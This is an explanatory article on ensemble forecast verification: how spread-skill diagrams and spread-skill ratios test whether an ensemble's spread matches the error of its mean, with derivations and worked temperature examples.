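# Spread-skill diagrams and spread-skill reliability: testing whether an ensemble's spread tracks its error

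## What are the spread and the skill of an ensemble?

An ensemble is a set of predictions of the same quantity for the same case, such as fifty forecasts of tomorrow's noon temperature in Oslo. Weather centres have run ensembles routinely since the 1990s, and people who build neural networks now do much the same. The average of the set is usually more accurate than a single prediction, and the amount by which the predictions differ may indicate how wrong that average is likely to be. For example, we would trust the average of the fifty forecasts more if they were all within a degree of one another than if they ranged from freezing to warm.

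Whether they deserve it varies from one ensemble to the next and has to be tested. A spread-skill diagram is a plot for testing it. The analyst groups many past cases by how much the predictions differed, then plots each group's typical error against its typical spread. Spread-skill reliability is a score that summarizes the plot as the average gap between error and spread.

### Members, mean, spread and error

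The individual predictions are the ensemble's members. Write $M$ for the number of members, $x_{ij}$ for the prediction of member $j$ in case $i$, and $y_i$ for the value that actually occurred. The ensemble mean is the plain average of the members:

$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}$$

The spread is the standard deviation of the members around that mean:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i\right)^2}$$

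The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the ensemble mean over a group of $N$ cases:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i-\bar{x}_i\right)^2}$$

Spread therefore exists for every single case, before anyone knows the outcome. RMSE needs outcomes, and a group of them.

If the five members of an ensemble forecast an afternoon's high as 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 degrees, their mean is 21. They differ from the mean by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 degrees, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. Dividing by 4 gives 5, so the spread is the square root of 5, or 2.24 degrees. If the observed high is 25, the ensemble mean is off by 4 degrees, almost twice the spread, and the observation lies outside the range of the members.

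One large miss is not enough to judge the ensemble's spread. If the mean missed by 1, 2 and 1 degrees on three other afternoons with the same spread, the four squared errors would average 5.5 and the RMSE would be 2.35, close to the spread of 2.24. Four cases are still far too few to judge the ensemble, but comparing the spread of a group of cases with the RMSE of the same group is the right method.

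The spread uses the divisor $M-1$ because members lie a little closer to their own mean than to the centre of the distribution they came from, and the smaller divisor corrects the variance for this. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) define the variance this way in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007) divide by $M$ in *Ensemble Forecasting*, which would give the five forecasts above a spread of 2.00. The two conventions differ by one percent with fifty members but by about twelve percent with five, which is enough to matter when comparing published figures.

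In a spread-skill diagram, "skill" means the RMSE of the ensemble mean, so lower is better. The term is confusing because forecasters generally use a skill score to measure improvement over a reference forecast, where higher is better. A line that rises from left to right on the diagram shows that errors grow as spread grows.

### Where the members come from

Weather centres make ensembles because small errors in the starting state of a forecast grow. Leutbecher and Palmer compared pairs of forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had started 12 hours apart, over 180 winter cases. The differences at first doubled about every two days, and after some 20 days the paired forecasts were almost as different as two states of the atmosphere picked at random. Nobody knows the starting state exactly, so a centre runs its model from many slightly altered versions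 of it. The model is also imperfect, so centres alter that too. In *CW3E's West-WRF 200-member Ensemble*, Delle Monache, Steinhoff and colleagues (2024) altered both to forecast rainstorms over the western United States. They took starting states from the 31-member American global ensemble and ECMWF's 51-member ensemble. They used each of 100 combinations of formulas for clouds, rain formation and the lowest layer of air in two runs, and added a different random disturbance to every run.

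In machine learning, the simplest way to make an ensemble is to train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks end up with different final weights, so their predictions differ slightly. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each pass, to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the network many times, and each run produces a member. A single network can also have several outputs, one per member, if its training penalises the whole set of outputs for departing from the distribution of true values. Generative models, such as diffusion models, turn random noise into a plausible outcome, so each new draw of noise gives a new member.

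Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues write in *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications* (2023) that two of these methods, separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, often give poor uncertainty estimates because nothing in the training optimizes the spread.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

A prediction can miss for two reasons. The same inputs may lead to different outcomes, because the process is chaotic or the measurements are rough, and then even the best possible model would miss. Machine-learning researchers call this aleatory uncertainty. The model may also be wrong, because its structure is unsuitable or it has seen too few similar cases, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

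Haynes and colleagues warn that mathematicians call only true randomness aleatory, whereas machine learning uses the term for all uncertainty that comes from the data set, including a systematic fault in an instrument. Aleatory uncertainty in the machine-learning sense can be reduced, although textbooks sometimes call it irreducible. Adding an informative input variable can shrink it while making the model harder to fit, which increases the uncertainty about the model.

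The distinction matters for spread because the RMSE contains both kinds of error, while many ensembles represent only one. Networks trained separately to minimise squared error each approximate the average outcome for given inputs. With plentiful examples, they arrive at nearly the same average, so their spread is small however noisy the outcomes are. They should differ more where examples are scarce, because the random starting weights matter more there. Their spread can therefore reflect uncertainty about the model, but it leaves out the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the networks' spread is only 1 degree, the ensemble mean will have an RMSE of at least 3 degrees, and the spread will be at most a third of the error. Monte Carlo dropout also leaves out the noise when the network is trained in this way. A single network with several outputs can represent the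 noise, but it gives no information about how a different model might have answered. Haynes and colleagues point out that developers can cover both kinds of error by combining methods, for example by applying dropout to a network that predicts a distribution.

In weather ensembles, altered starting states represent errors in the starting state, and altered models represent errors in the model. Leutbecher and Palmer stress that these two sources of error are not really separable in the atmosphere, because forecasters use the model itself to estimate the starting state.

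### Reliable, underdispersed, overdispersed

In a presentation on ensemble forecasting, Rodwell defines a reliable system as one in which the truth can be regarded as another member of the ensemble. In statistical terms, the members and the truth are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Someone given five forecasts and one observation, all unlabelled, would have no statistical way to tell which was the observation.

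If the truth behaves like a sixth member alongside the five temperature forecasts, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it will be the highest or lowest a third of the time. The reading of 25 degrees, which is above every forecast, is therefore not by itself evidence against the ensemble.

In a reliable ensemble, spread and error should match on average, apart from a small correction for the number of members. An ensemble is underdispersed, or overconfident, if its spread is too small for its errors, and overdispersed, or underconfident, if its spread is too large. Underdispersion is common in weather forecasting. In the 2024 study by Delle Monache and colleagues, the 200-member ensemble and the two global ensembles it drew on had too little spread in their rainfall forecasts one and three days ahead.

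These labels can mislead because a constant bias in the forecasts increases the error without changing the spread, which looks the same as underdispersion, as Dirkson and Buehner note. If the five-member ensemble scattered correctly, with its spread of 2.24 degrees, but always ran 2 degrees too cold, its RMSE would be about 3 degrees, and widening the spread would be the wrong fix.

### Three demands on spread

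Reliability alone does not make an ensemble informative. Fifty values drawn at random from the climate record, without regard to today's weather, would form what Leutbecher and Palmer call a perfect ensemble, because the truth is one more draw from the same record. The ensemble's spread would be the right size, but we couldn't use it to tell whether today is easier to forecast than yesterday.

People may want any of three things from an ensemble's spread. They may want it to be the right size on average over all cases. They may want it to be the right size case by case, large when large errors are likely and small when they are not. Or they may only want it to rank cases correctly, whatever its units, so that they know which predictions to distrust.

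These demands come apart easily. Imagine a place with calm and stormy days in equal number, where the ensemble mean has an RMSE of 1 degree on calm days and 3 on stormy ones. Over all days the RMSE is the square root of 5, or 2.24. Here are five ensembles that share this mean and differ only in spread, with the average taken as a root mean square:

| Spread on calm days | Spread on stormy days | Right on average? | Right case by case? | Right ranking? |
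|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.00 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2.24 | 2.24 | yes | no | no |
| 2.00 | 2.45 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | no | no | yes |
| 3.00 | 1.00 | yes | no | reversed |

Four of the five ensembles have the right spread on average, including the one whose spread is smallest on the days with the largest errors. A check of the overall average alone would pass these four and fail the ensemble with spreads of 0.50 and 1.50, even though a user could correct that one by doubling every spread.

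Sometimes a user only needs the spread to rank cases by their likely error. Haynes and colleagues describe a test of this in which the analyst discards the cases with the highest spread and checks whether the error of the remaining cases falls. In their synthetic example, discarding at least 30 percent of cases kept the error below 1.0 for three of four networks; the exception used Monte Carlo dropout. A forecaster could find the spread at that cut-off, use the network when the spread is below it, and use a second method otherwise. This test does not check whether the spread is the right size. The spread-skill diagram does, but Haynes and colleagues point out that a model can do well on it without ranking its own uncertainty accurately.

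The most ambitious requirement is that the spread be the right size in each individual case, and this is the main reason for running an ensemble. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* compares ensembles with statistical forecasting models, which assume the same amount of noise every day, whereas an ensemble can estimate it afresh for each forecast. That estimate is hard to check because each case has only one outcome, which cannot reveal the distribution it came from. For the same reason, we should not expect a strong correlation between spread and the error in single cases. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) observe in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that even a perfect ensemble need not show one. One way around this problem is to group cases with similar spread.

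### Where the diagram came from

Accounts of ensemble forecasting often go back to Leith (1974), which Dirkson and Buehner cite for the idea that an ensemble's variance measures forecast uncertainty. Leith himself studied how much accuracy a forecaster gains by averaging a limited number of runs, so his paper is a precursor of ensemble forecasting more than of the spread-skill diagram. Using a theory of two-dimensional turbulence, he found that, with the observing network of the time, averaging considerably improved wind forecasts two to five days ahead, largely because it removes small-scale detail that the forecasts get wrong.

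Delle Monache and colleagues (2024) cite a 1989 paper by Huug van den Dool, along with their own earlier work, for the spread-skill plot. Van den Dool forecast the weather by searching the record for past days that resembled the present one, and found that the spread among the matches predicted forecast skill well. In *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013) revived a related idea by finding past forecasts that resembled the current one and using the observations that followed them as the ensemble members.

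Haynes and colleagues credit the spread-skill plot to that 2013 paper, which is reasonable as a source for the plot, but the plot is older. Besides the 1989 paper, Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* (2009) lists "spread-reliability" among the diagnostics for ensembles, and Dirkson and Buehner cite a binned plot of spread against error from 2012. Haynes and colleagues brought the diagram to users of neural networks, along with a formula for spread-skill reliability and computer code.

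The terms are still used inconsistently. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) uses "skill-spread" reliability for a property of weather and river forecasts. Nine years later, Haynes and colleagues gave nearly the same name to a distance. Plot names are inconsistent too. In the manual for METplus, a software package for checking weather forecasts, the page *Spread vs. Skill Plots* describes a chart that shows spread and RMSE as two separate curves, typically plotted against how many hours or days ahead the forecast is. The chart doesn't group forecasts by spread, so it can show that spread and error grow together over a week, but not whether spread distinguishes days when the forecast is likely to be accurate from days when it isn't.

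## Why should spread equal error in a reliable ensemble?

In a reliable ensemble, the truth behaves like one more member. The members typically lie about one spread from their mean, so the truth should lie about that far from it too. The match is only approximate because the mean is calculated from the members without the truth. The size of the mismatch depends only on the number of members.

### The derivation for independent draws

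Suppose that in some case the truth $y$ and the $M$ members are independent draws from one distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The error of the ensemble mean then has two parts:

$$y-\bar{x} = (y-\mu) - (\bar{x}-\mu)$$

The first part is the distance between the outcome and the centre of the distribution. Its expected square is $v$, and adding members does nothing to reduce it. The second part arises because the average of a finite number of members misses the centre a little. Averaging $M$ independent draws divides the variance by $M$, so the expected square of this part is $v/M$. The truth and the members are independent, so the product of the two parts is zero on average and the expected squares simply add:

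$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar{x})^2\right] = v + \frac{v}{M} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,v$$

The ensemble variance $s^2$, with $M-1$ in the denominator, has the expected value $v$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar{x})^2\right] = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\right]$$

The variance $v$ may change from day to day, but the relation holds for expected values in each case, so it also holds for averages over many cases. For the five temperature forecasts with a variance of 5, the expected squared error is 6/5 × 5 = 6, which gives an RMSE of 2.45 degrees and a spread of 2.24 degrees.

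Analysts who divide the variance by $M$ need a larger factor, because their variance comes out smaller. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) gives it as $(M+1)/(M-1)$. The five forecasts have a variance of 4 under that convention, and 6/4 of 4 is again 6. Taking square roots gives the factors by which the RMSE of a reliable ensemble should exceed its spread:

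| Members | Spread computed with $M-1$ | Spread computed with $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

With fifty members we can usually ignore the factor. With two, leaving it out would make a perfectly reliable ensemble look seriously overconfident.

By the same formula, a single member of a reliable ensemble has an expected squared error of $2v$, while the mean of a very large one has an expected squared error of $v$. Averaging can therefore cut the RMSE by at most 29 percent, and ten members are enough to cut it by 26 percent.

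### A proof without independence

The version of this result in Leutbecher and Palmer's review assumes independence, which is a stronger assumption than necessary. Dirkson and Buehner credit Fortin and colleagues (2014) with a proof that assumes only exchangeability, and have also published their own proof. Murphy had already presented the relation in 1988.

There is a short way to see why exchangeability is enough. Let $D$ be the expected squared difference between two members. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, $D$ is also the expected squared difference between the truth and any member. The ensemble variance is half the average squared difference over all pairs of members, so its expected value is $D/2$. For the squared error we need an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

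$$(y-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(y-x_j)^2 - \frac{M-1}{M}\,s^2$$

The five forecasts and the reading of 25 degrees confirm it. The reading differs from the members by 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 degrees, and the average of the squares is 20. Subtracting 4/5 of the variance of 5 leaves 16, which is the square of the 4-degree miss. Taking expected values on both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar{x})^2\right] = D - \frac{M-1}{M}\cdot\frac{D}{2} = \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{D}{2} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\right]$$

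The argument needs only one consequence of exchangeability, that the mean-square distance between the truth and the members equals the mean-square distance between pairs of members. Conversely, if spread and error match after the correction for $M$, these two distances must be equal. Comparing overall spread with overall error tests only this equality, so an ensemble with compensating faults can pass.

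### When the members are not exchangeable

Some ensembles break the assumption by design. In *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, Scher and Messori (2020) built one ensemble from pairs of members, adding a disturbance to the starting state for one member and subtracting it for the other. The disturbances cancel in the ensemble mean, which therefore starts exactly at the undisturbed state, and the term $v/M$ disappears. If the disturbances have the right size, the expected squared error is $v$, while the computed variance averages $Mv/(M-1)$. With ten members, the squared error should then be 0.9 times the variance instead of 1.1 times, and the usual correction would make the ensemble appear about 11 percent overdispersed. Scher and Messori used 100 members, which reduces the discrepancy to 1 percent. The discrepancy should also fade during the forecast as the paired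 members stop mirroring each other.

The right value of $M$ may also be unclear. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) studies a simple mathematical stand-in for the atmosphere, in which machine-learned random terms represent the small-scale processes. One of its ensembles combined several starting states with several random versions of the model, with $M$ set to the product of the two numbers. Strictly, runs that share a starting state resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, so the product overstates the number of independent draws. This made little difference in practice, because the diagnostics were nearly identical to those from an ordinary ensemble in which every member had its own random terms.

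For separately trained neural networks, the more serious problem is error that all the members share. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of river-flow forecasts, splits each network's error into a common part, due to the shared data, architecture and training objective, and a part due to the random seed. The common part cancels when we subtract one member from another, so it adds nothing to the spread, but all of it remains in the error of the mean. The study divides error by spread and applies the same correction for $M$, so a corrected value above 1 indicates error that the members' disagreement does not represent. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help, because it shrinks only the part due to the seed.

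### Why the variances come first

The relation is between average variance and average squared error. Averaging each case's standard deviation instead gives the wrong answer whenever the spread varies. Scher and Messori call this a common pitfall.

In the earlier example of calm and stormy days, a large, reliable ensemble might have spreads of 1 and 3 degrees. The average of the two spreads is 2, but the expected RMSE is 2.24. Dividing 2 by 2.24 gives 0.89, so the ensemble looks underdispersed although it is reliable. If we instead average the variances, 1 and 9, we get 5, and the root-mean-square spread is 2.24, which matches the expected RMSE.

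The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance of the spreads, which here is $5 = 4 + 1$. So the shortfall grows as the spread varies more from case to case, and that variation is what makes an ensemble informative. Under the faulty method, the uninformative ensemble with a spread of 2.24 every day would score a perfect 1, higher than the ensemble that correctly separates calm days from stormy ones. Random noise in the spread of a small ensemble adds to the shortfall.

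A similar mistake is to take the square root of each squared error before averaging. This gives the mean absolute error, which is smaller than the RMSE, about 0.80 times as large if the errors follow a normal distribution. Comparing it with the spread would then make a reliable ensemble look overdispersed by about a quarter.

For forecasts on a map, the averaging covers locations as well as dates. Scher and Messori averaged the variances over all grid points and forecasts before taking the square root, and did the same with the squared errors. They gave every grid point equal weight, although points on a latitude-longitude grid are closer together near the poles. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), which describes a Google DeepMind diffusion model for 15-day global ensemble forecasts, weights each point by the area it represents. With either choice, spread should still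 equal error in a reliable ensemble as long as both get the same weights, but the two choices can give different results for an ensemble that is reliable in some regions and not in others.

### The spread-skill ratio

The simplest summary of the comparison is the spread-skill ratio, the root-mean-square spread over all cases divided by the RMSE over the same cases:

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^2}}{\mathrm{RMSE}}$$

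The ratio of spread to error should be 1. If bias is small, a lower ratio suggests underdispersion and a higher one suggests overdispersion. Without a correction for ensemble size, however, a reliable ensemble of ten members would have a ratio of 0.95. Developers correct for this in two ways.

Price and colleagues multiply the ratio by the factor derived above. Writing $S^2$ for the average variance and $\epsilon^2$ for the mean squared error, their version is

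$$\mathrm{SSR}_{\text{GenCast}} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\cdot\frac{S}{\epsilon}$$

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, correct the error instead. Their model, NeuralGCM, combines a conventional solver for the equations of the atmosphere with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation. They reason that the squared error is too large by the variance divided by $M$, because the mean of a finite ensemble wobbles around the mean that an unlimited number of members would have. They subtract that amount:

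$$\mathrm{SSR}_{\text{NeuralGCM}} = \sqrt{\frac{S^2}{\epsilon^2 - S^2/M}}$$

Both versions equal 1 when the squared error is $(M+1)/M$ times the variance, so they agree about what a reliable ensemble is. They disagree slightly about how far an unreliable one has missed. With ten members, the results are:

| Average variance | Mean squared error | Uncorrected ratio | GenCast's version | NeuralGCM's version |
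|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.58 |

NeuralGCM's version always lies further from 1 when the ensemble is unreliable. The difference matters most when comparing ensembles of different sizes. If the system in the first row of the table were run with other numbers of members, its average variance would stay at 0.5, but its squared error would be 1.20 with two members and 0.96 with fifty, because a mean of fewer members varies more. GenCast's version then gives 0.79 with two members, 0.74 with ten and 0.73 with fifty, so the system seems to become less reliable as members are added. NeuralGCM's version gives 0.73 at every size. It is the better choice for comparing a small ensemble with a large one, although it fails if the variance is so large that the subtraction makes the denominator zero or negative.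 With fifty members or more, the choice hardly matters unless the ratio is far from 1.

Recomputing a published ratio requires knowing which error it uses. Kochkov and colleagues use the reduced error only for the ratio and report the ordinary RMSE elsewhere, so dividing their spread by their published RMSE gives the uncorrected ratio.

Dirkson and Buehner work with a difference in place of a ratio:

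$$\delta = \frac{M+1}{M}\,S^2 - \epsilon^2$$

The target for $\delta$ is zero, and negative values suggest underdispersion. For the first row of the table, $\delta$ is $0.55 - 1 = -0.45$. The expected value of this difference does not depend on the number of cases, whereas the expected value of a ratio of two noisy averages generally does. However, the size of $\delta$ depends on the units and on how variable the weather is, so a value of −0.45 square degrees may be trivial in one place and serious in another.

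### Errors in the observations

So far $y$ has been the true value, but analysts only have a measurement of it. If the measurements are unbiased and their errors are independent of both the forecasts and the truth, those errors add their own variance $\sigma_o^2$ to the mean squared error. The ensemble members are forecasts of the true temperature and do not include the thermometer's error, so the spread does not grow to match. The remedy is to subtract the variance again:

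$$\epsilon^2_{\text{true}} \approx \epsilon^2_{\text{measured}} - \sigma_o^2$$

A reliable ensemble of ten members with a spread of 1 degree has an expected squared error of 1.1 against the truth. If the thermometers' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, they add 0.25, and the measured squared error is 1.35. The spread-skill ratio, with GenCast's correction for ensemble size, then falls from 1 to 0.90. Subtracting 0.25 from the measured squared error brings the ratio back to 1.

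The subtraction requires an accurate estimate of $\sigma_o$. An analyst who believed that the thermometers' errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees would subtract 0.49 and get a ratio of 1.13, making the same reliable ensemble appear overdispersed. The problem is worst for short-range forecasts, where the forecast error is small and measurement error makes up much of the total. If the ensemble's spread had grown to 3 degrees by the end of the week, the thermometers' errors would lower the ratio only to 0.99, and we could leave out the correction.

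Developers of global forecasts often compare them instead with an analysis, an estimate of the whole state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a model. Price and colleagues compare GenCast with ERA5, the archive of analyses they trained it on, and ECMWF's ensemble with ECMWF's own operational analysis. This makes the comparison fairer, but the errors of an analysis are not independent of the forecasts, because the forecasts also start from an analysis.

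Error in the analysis can make the measured error too small, the opposite of a thermometer's effect. Suppose that the analysis is typically wrong by 0.5 degrees and that the members' starting states correctly scatter around it by 0.5 degrees. At the start of the forecast, the ensemble mean almost coincides with the analysis, so the measured error is close to zero and the correct spread looks far too large. As Price and colleagues point out, an ensemble that ignored the uncertainty and started every member from the analysis itself would score best at that moment. Subtracting an error variance would worsen the problem by making the measured error even smaller.

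## How is a spread-skill diagram drawn and read?

A spread-skill diagram compares spread with error separately for cases with small, medium and large spread, so it can show whether errors are larger when the spread is larger. The spread-skill ratio cannot show this because it compares spread with error over all cases at once.

### Drawing the diagram

The analyst needs a set of past cases with known outcomes, and then follows six steps:

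1. Compute the ensemble mean and the spread of every case.
2. Sort the cases by spread.
3. Cut the sorted list into bins.
4. Compute the typical spread and the RMSE of the ensemble mean in each bin.
5. Plot one point per bin, with spread on the horizontal axis and RMSE on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.
6. Add a histogram of the number of cases in each bin.

The same plot has other names outside meteorology. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) applies these steps to any model that predicts a standard deviation as well as a value. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) calls the resulting plot a "reliability diagram" or an "error-based calibration plot".

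Suppose that six temperature forecasts sit next to one another in the sorted list and form a bin:

| Spread | Ensemble mean | Observed | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 17 | −4 | 16 |
| 2.2 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.3 | 17 | 14 | −3 | 9 |
| 2.4 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 9 |

The squared errors average 6.5, so the RMSE is 2.55 degrees. The squared spreads average 5.09, so the root-mean-square spread is 2.26 degrees. The point therefore goes 2.26 across and 2.55 up, a little above the diagonal. A reliable ten-member ensemble with this spread would have an expected RMSE of 2.37 degrees, and six cases are far too few to distinguish 2.55 from 2.37.

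Haynes and colleagues use slightly different arithmetic. For bin $k$, which holds $N_k$ cases, they plot

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i\in k}\left(y_i-\bar{x}_i\right)^2}\quad\text{against}\quad \mathrm{SD}_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i\in k}s_i$$

They average the standard deviations, which is the pitfall described earlier. This makes little difference in a narrow bin, where the spread hardly varies. The six forecasts, for example, have an average spread of 2.25 and a root mean square spread of 2.26. The last bin on the right is often much wider. If its spreads were distributed evenly between 4 and 12 degrees, their average would be 8.00 but their root mean square would be 8.33, so a large, reliable ensemble would appear 0.33 degrees above the diagonal.

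### Reading the curve

A point above the diagonal means the errors are larger than the spread, so the ensemble is underdispersed for cases with that much spread, while a point below means it is overdispersed. The five ensembles from the earlier example of calm and stormy days produce most of the shapes a curve can take. All five have an RMSE of 1 degree on calm days and 3 degrees on stormy days.

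| Spread on calm, stormy days | Points (spread, error) | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 3.00 | (1.00, 1) and (3.00, 3) | on the diagonal |
| 0.50, 1.50 | (0.50, 1) and (1.50, 3) | above the diagonal and twice as steep |
| 2.00, 2.45 | (2.00, 1) and (2.45, 3) | very steep, crossing the diagonal |
| 2.24, 2.24 | (2.24, 2.24) | a single point on the diagonal |
| 3.00, 1.00 | (1.00, 3) and (3.00, 1) | falling from left to right |

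A curve steeper than the diagonal means that the spread increases less than the error does on days that are hard to forecast. A curve shallower than the diagonal means that the spread varies more between cases than the error does, which also happens by chance in small ensembles. If the curve is horizontal, the spread does not help predict the size of the error.

Points clustered at one value of spread are easy to misread, because they can lie exactly on the diagonal even though the spread does not distinguish one case from another. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* therefore proposes also reporting the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the spreads divided by their average. The coefficient is 0.5 for the ensemble with spreads of 1 and 3 degrees and 0 for the one whose spread is always 2.24 degrees.

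The histogram shows how much each part of the curve matters. Haynes and colleagues trained four networks to estimate the dewpoint, a measure of humidity, at different heights in the atmosphere. For three of them, the curve stayed close to the diagonal up to a spread of about 8°C and then dropped below it. That drop takes up much of the plot but contains very few cases. The fourth network used Monte Carlo dropout, and its spread rarely exceeded 3°C, although the RMSE of its mean was 4.9°C.

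### Plots against lead time

Many papers plot spread and RMSE against lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for), as in the METplus chart mentioned earlier. Some software can do the calculations for both this plot and the spread-skill diagram. In MILES-CREDIT's *credit.verification.ensemble*, a module for checking weather forecasts, one function computes overall spread and error, and another groups the cases by spread before computing them.

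The two plots can favour different ensembles. In *Improving Medium-Range Ensemble Weather Forecasts with Hierarchical Ensemble Transformers*, Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of correcting ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of temperature near the ground. They compared a neural network called PoET with a simpler statistical method that adjusts the mean and the spread separately at each place. In the plot against lead time, the simpler method kept average spread closer to average error, and PoET did worst in the first hours. In the spread-skill diagrams for two and four days ahead, however, PoET's spread reflected the likely error more accurately. The lead-time plot can hide this because it averages over all cases.

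### Choices that change the picture

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) divides the range from the smallest to the largest uncertainty into bins of equal width. Most ensembles have many cases with small spread and few with large spread, so the bins on the right may be nearly empty and their points may be noisy. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) instead uses 15 bins with the same number of cases in each. This avoids nearly empty bins, but the last bin may combine moderately uncertain cases with extremely uncertain ones. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* proposes a scheme that mixes the two.

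Using too few bins hides faults. With a single bin, the ensemble with spreads of 2.00 and 2.45 degrees would produce one point on the diagonal. Using too many leaves so few cases in each bin that the RMSE varies widely by chance. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the RMSE of $n$ cases typically varies by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 10 percent for 50 cases and 4 percent for 333. Errors at neighbouring places on a weather map are not independent, so the real variation is larger.

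Analysts can estimate this variation by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the cases many times, allowing repeats, and measuring how far each point moves. For weather maps, they should resample whole forecasts rather than single grid points, because neighbouring grid points are not independent.

**Standard deviation or variance.** Some analysts plot mean squared error against average variance instead of RMSE against standard deviation. The diagonal is still the target, but the plotted curve can have a different shape. If a constant bias or thermometer noise adds the same amount to the squared error in every case, the points for an otherwise reliable ensemble form a line parallel to the diagonal on variance axes. On standard-deviation axes, they form a curve that starts well above the diagonal and approaches it as the spread grows. For example, if the added amount is 1 square degree,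 a spread of 1 degree goes with an RMSE of 1.41 degrees, and a spread of 3 degrees with 3.16. A reader of the standard-deviation plot might wrongly conclude that the ensemble underestimates error mainly when its spread is small, although the variance falls short by the same amount at every spread.

Yang and Yee (2023) plot RMSE on the horizontal axis and spread on the vertical axis in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*. Points where the ensemble is underdispersed then lie below the diagonal, and a steep curve means that spread varies too much.

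### Bins of relative spread

In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) bin by relative spread. They made a ten-member ensemble from Aurora, a neural-network weather model that gives only one forecast. The relative spread at each place on the map is the spread there divided by the root-mean-square spread over the whole map in the same forecast. They sort places into 14 bins, from a relative spread below one eighth to one above eight, with each boundary about 1.41 times the one before. The axes still show actual spread and error.

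Multiplying every spread by the same factor leaves each place in the same bin. Walt and colleagues point out that this shifts the curve along the spread axis without changing its slope. That is true on logarithmic axes, where every point moves by the same distance; on ordinary axes the curve also stretches. Suppose three bins have spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees and errors of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 degrees, so the ensemble is underdispersed in all three. Multiplying the spreads by 1.5 gives 0.75, 1.5 and 3 degrees. The middle point is now on the diagonal, but the first is still above it and the last has moved below it. Each doubling of the spread still goes with an error only 1.5 times as large.

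Walt and colleagues got a similar result when they corrected the spread of their own forecasts with factors that depended on lead time and the size of the weather pattern. The overall match between spread and error improved and the curves moved to the right, but their slope stayed the same, and the ensemble was still overconfident where its spread was low.

With relative bins, a place with twice the day's typical spread goes into the same bin whether the day is quiet or turbulent. The diagram therefore mainly tests whether the ensemble identifies the uncertain places on a map, and is less suited to testing whether it identifies the uncertain days.

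### Why the outcome must not decide the bin

Spread is a fair basis for grouping because it is known before the outcome. An analyst could also group cases by season, location or predicted value, and the points for a large ensemble that is reliable in each group should still lie on the diagonal. This expectation no longer holds if the outcome helps determine a case's group.

The problem is clearest when cases are sorted by the size of the error. Take a large, reliable ensemble with a constant spread of 2 degrees and normally distributed errors. If we sort its cases by absolute error and split them into thirds, the RMSE is 0.49 degrees in the first third, 1.40 in the second and 3.13 in the last. The points form a vertical column at a spread of 2, and the ensemble appears badly overdispersed in the first two bins and badly underdispersed in the last.

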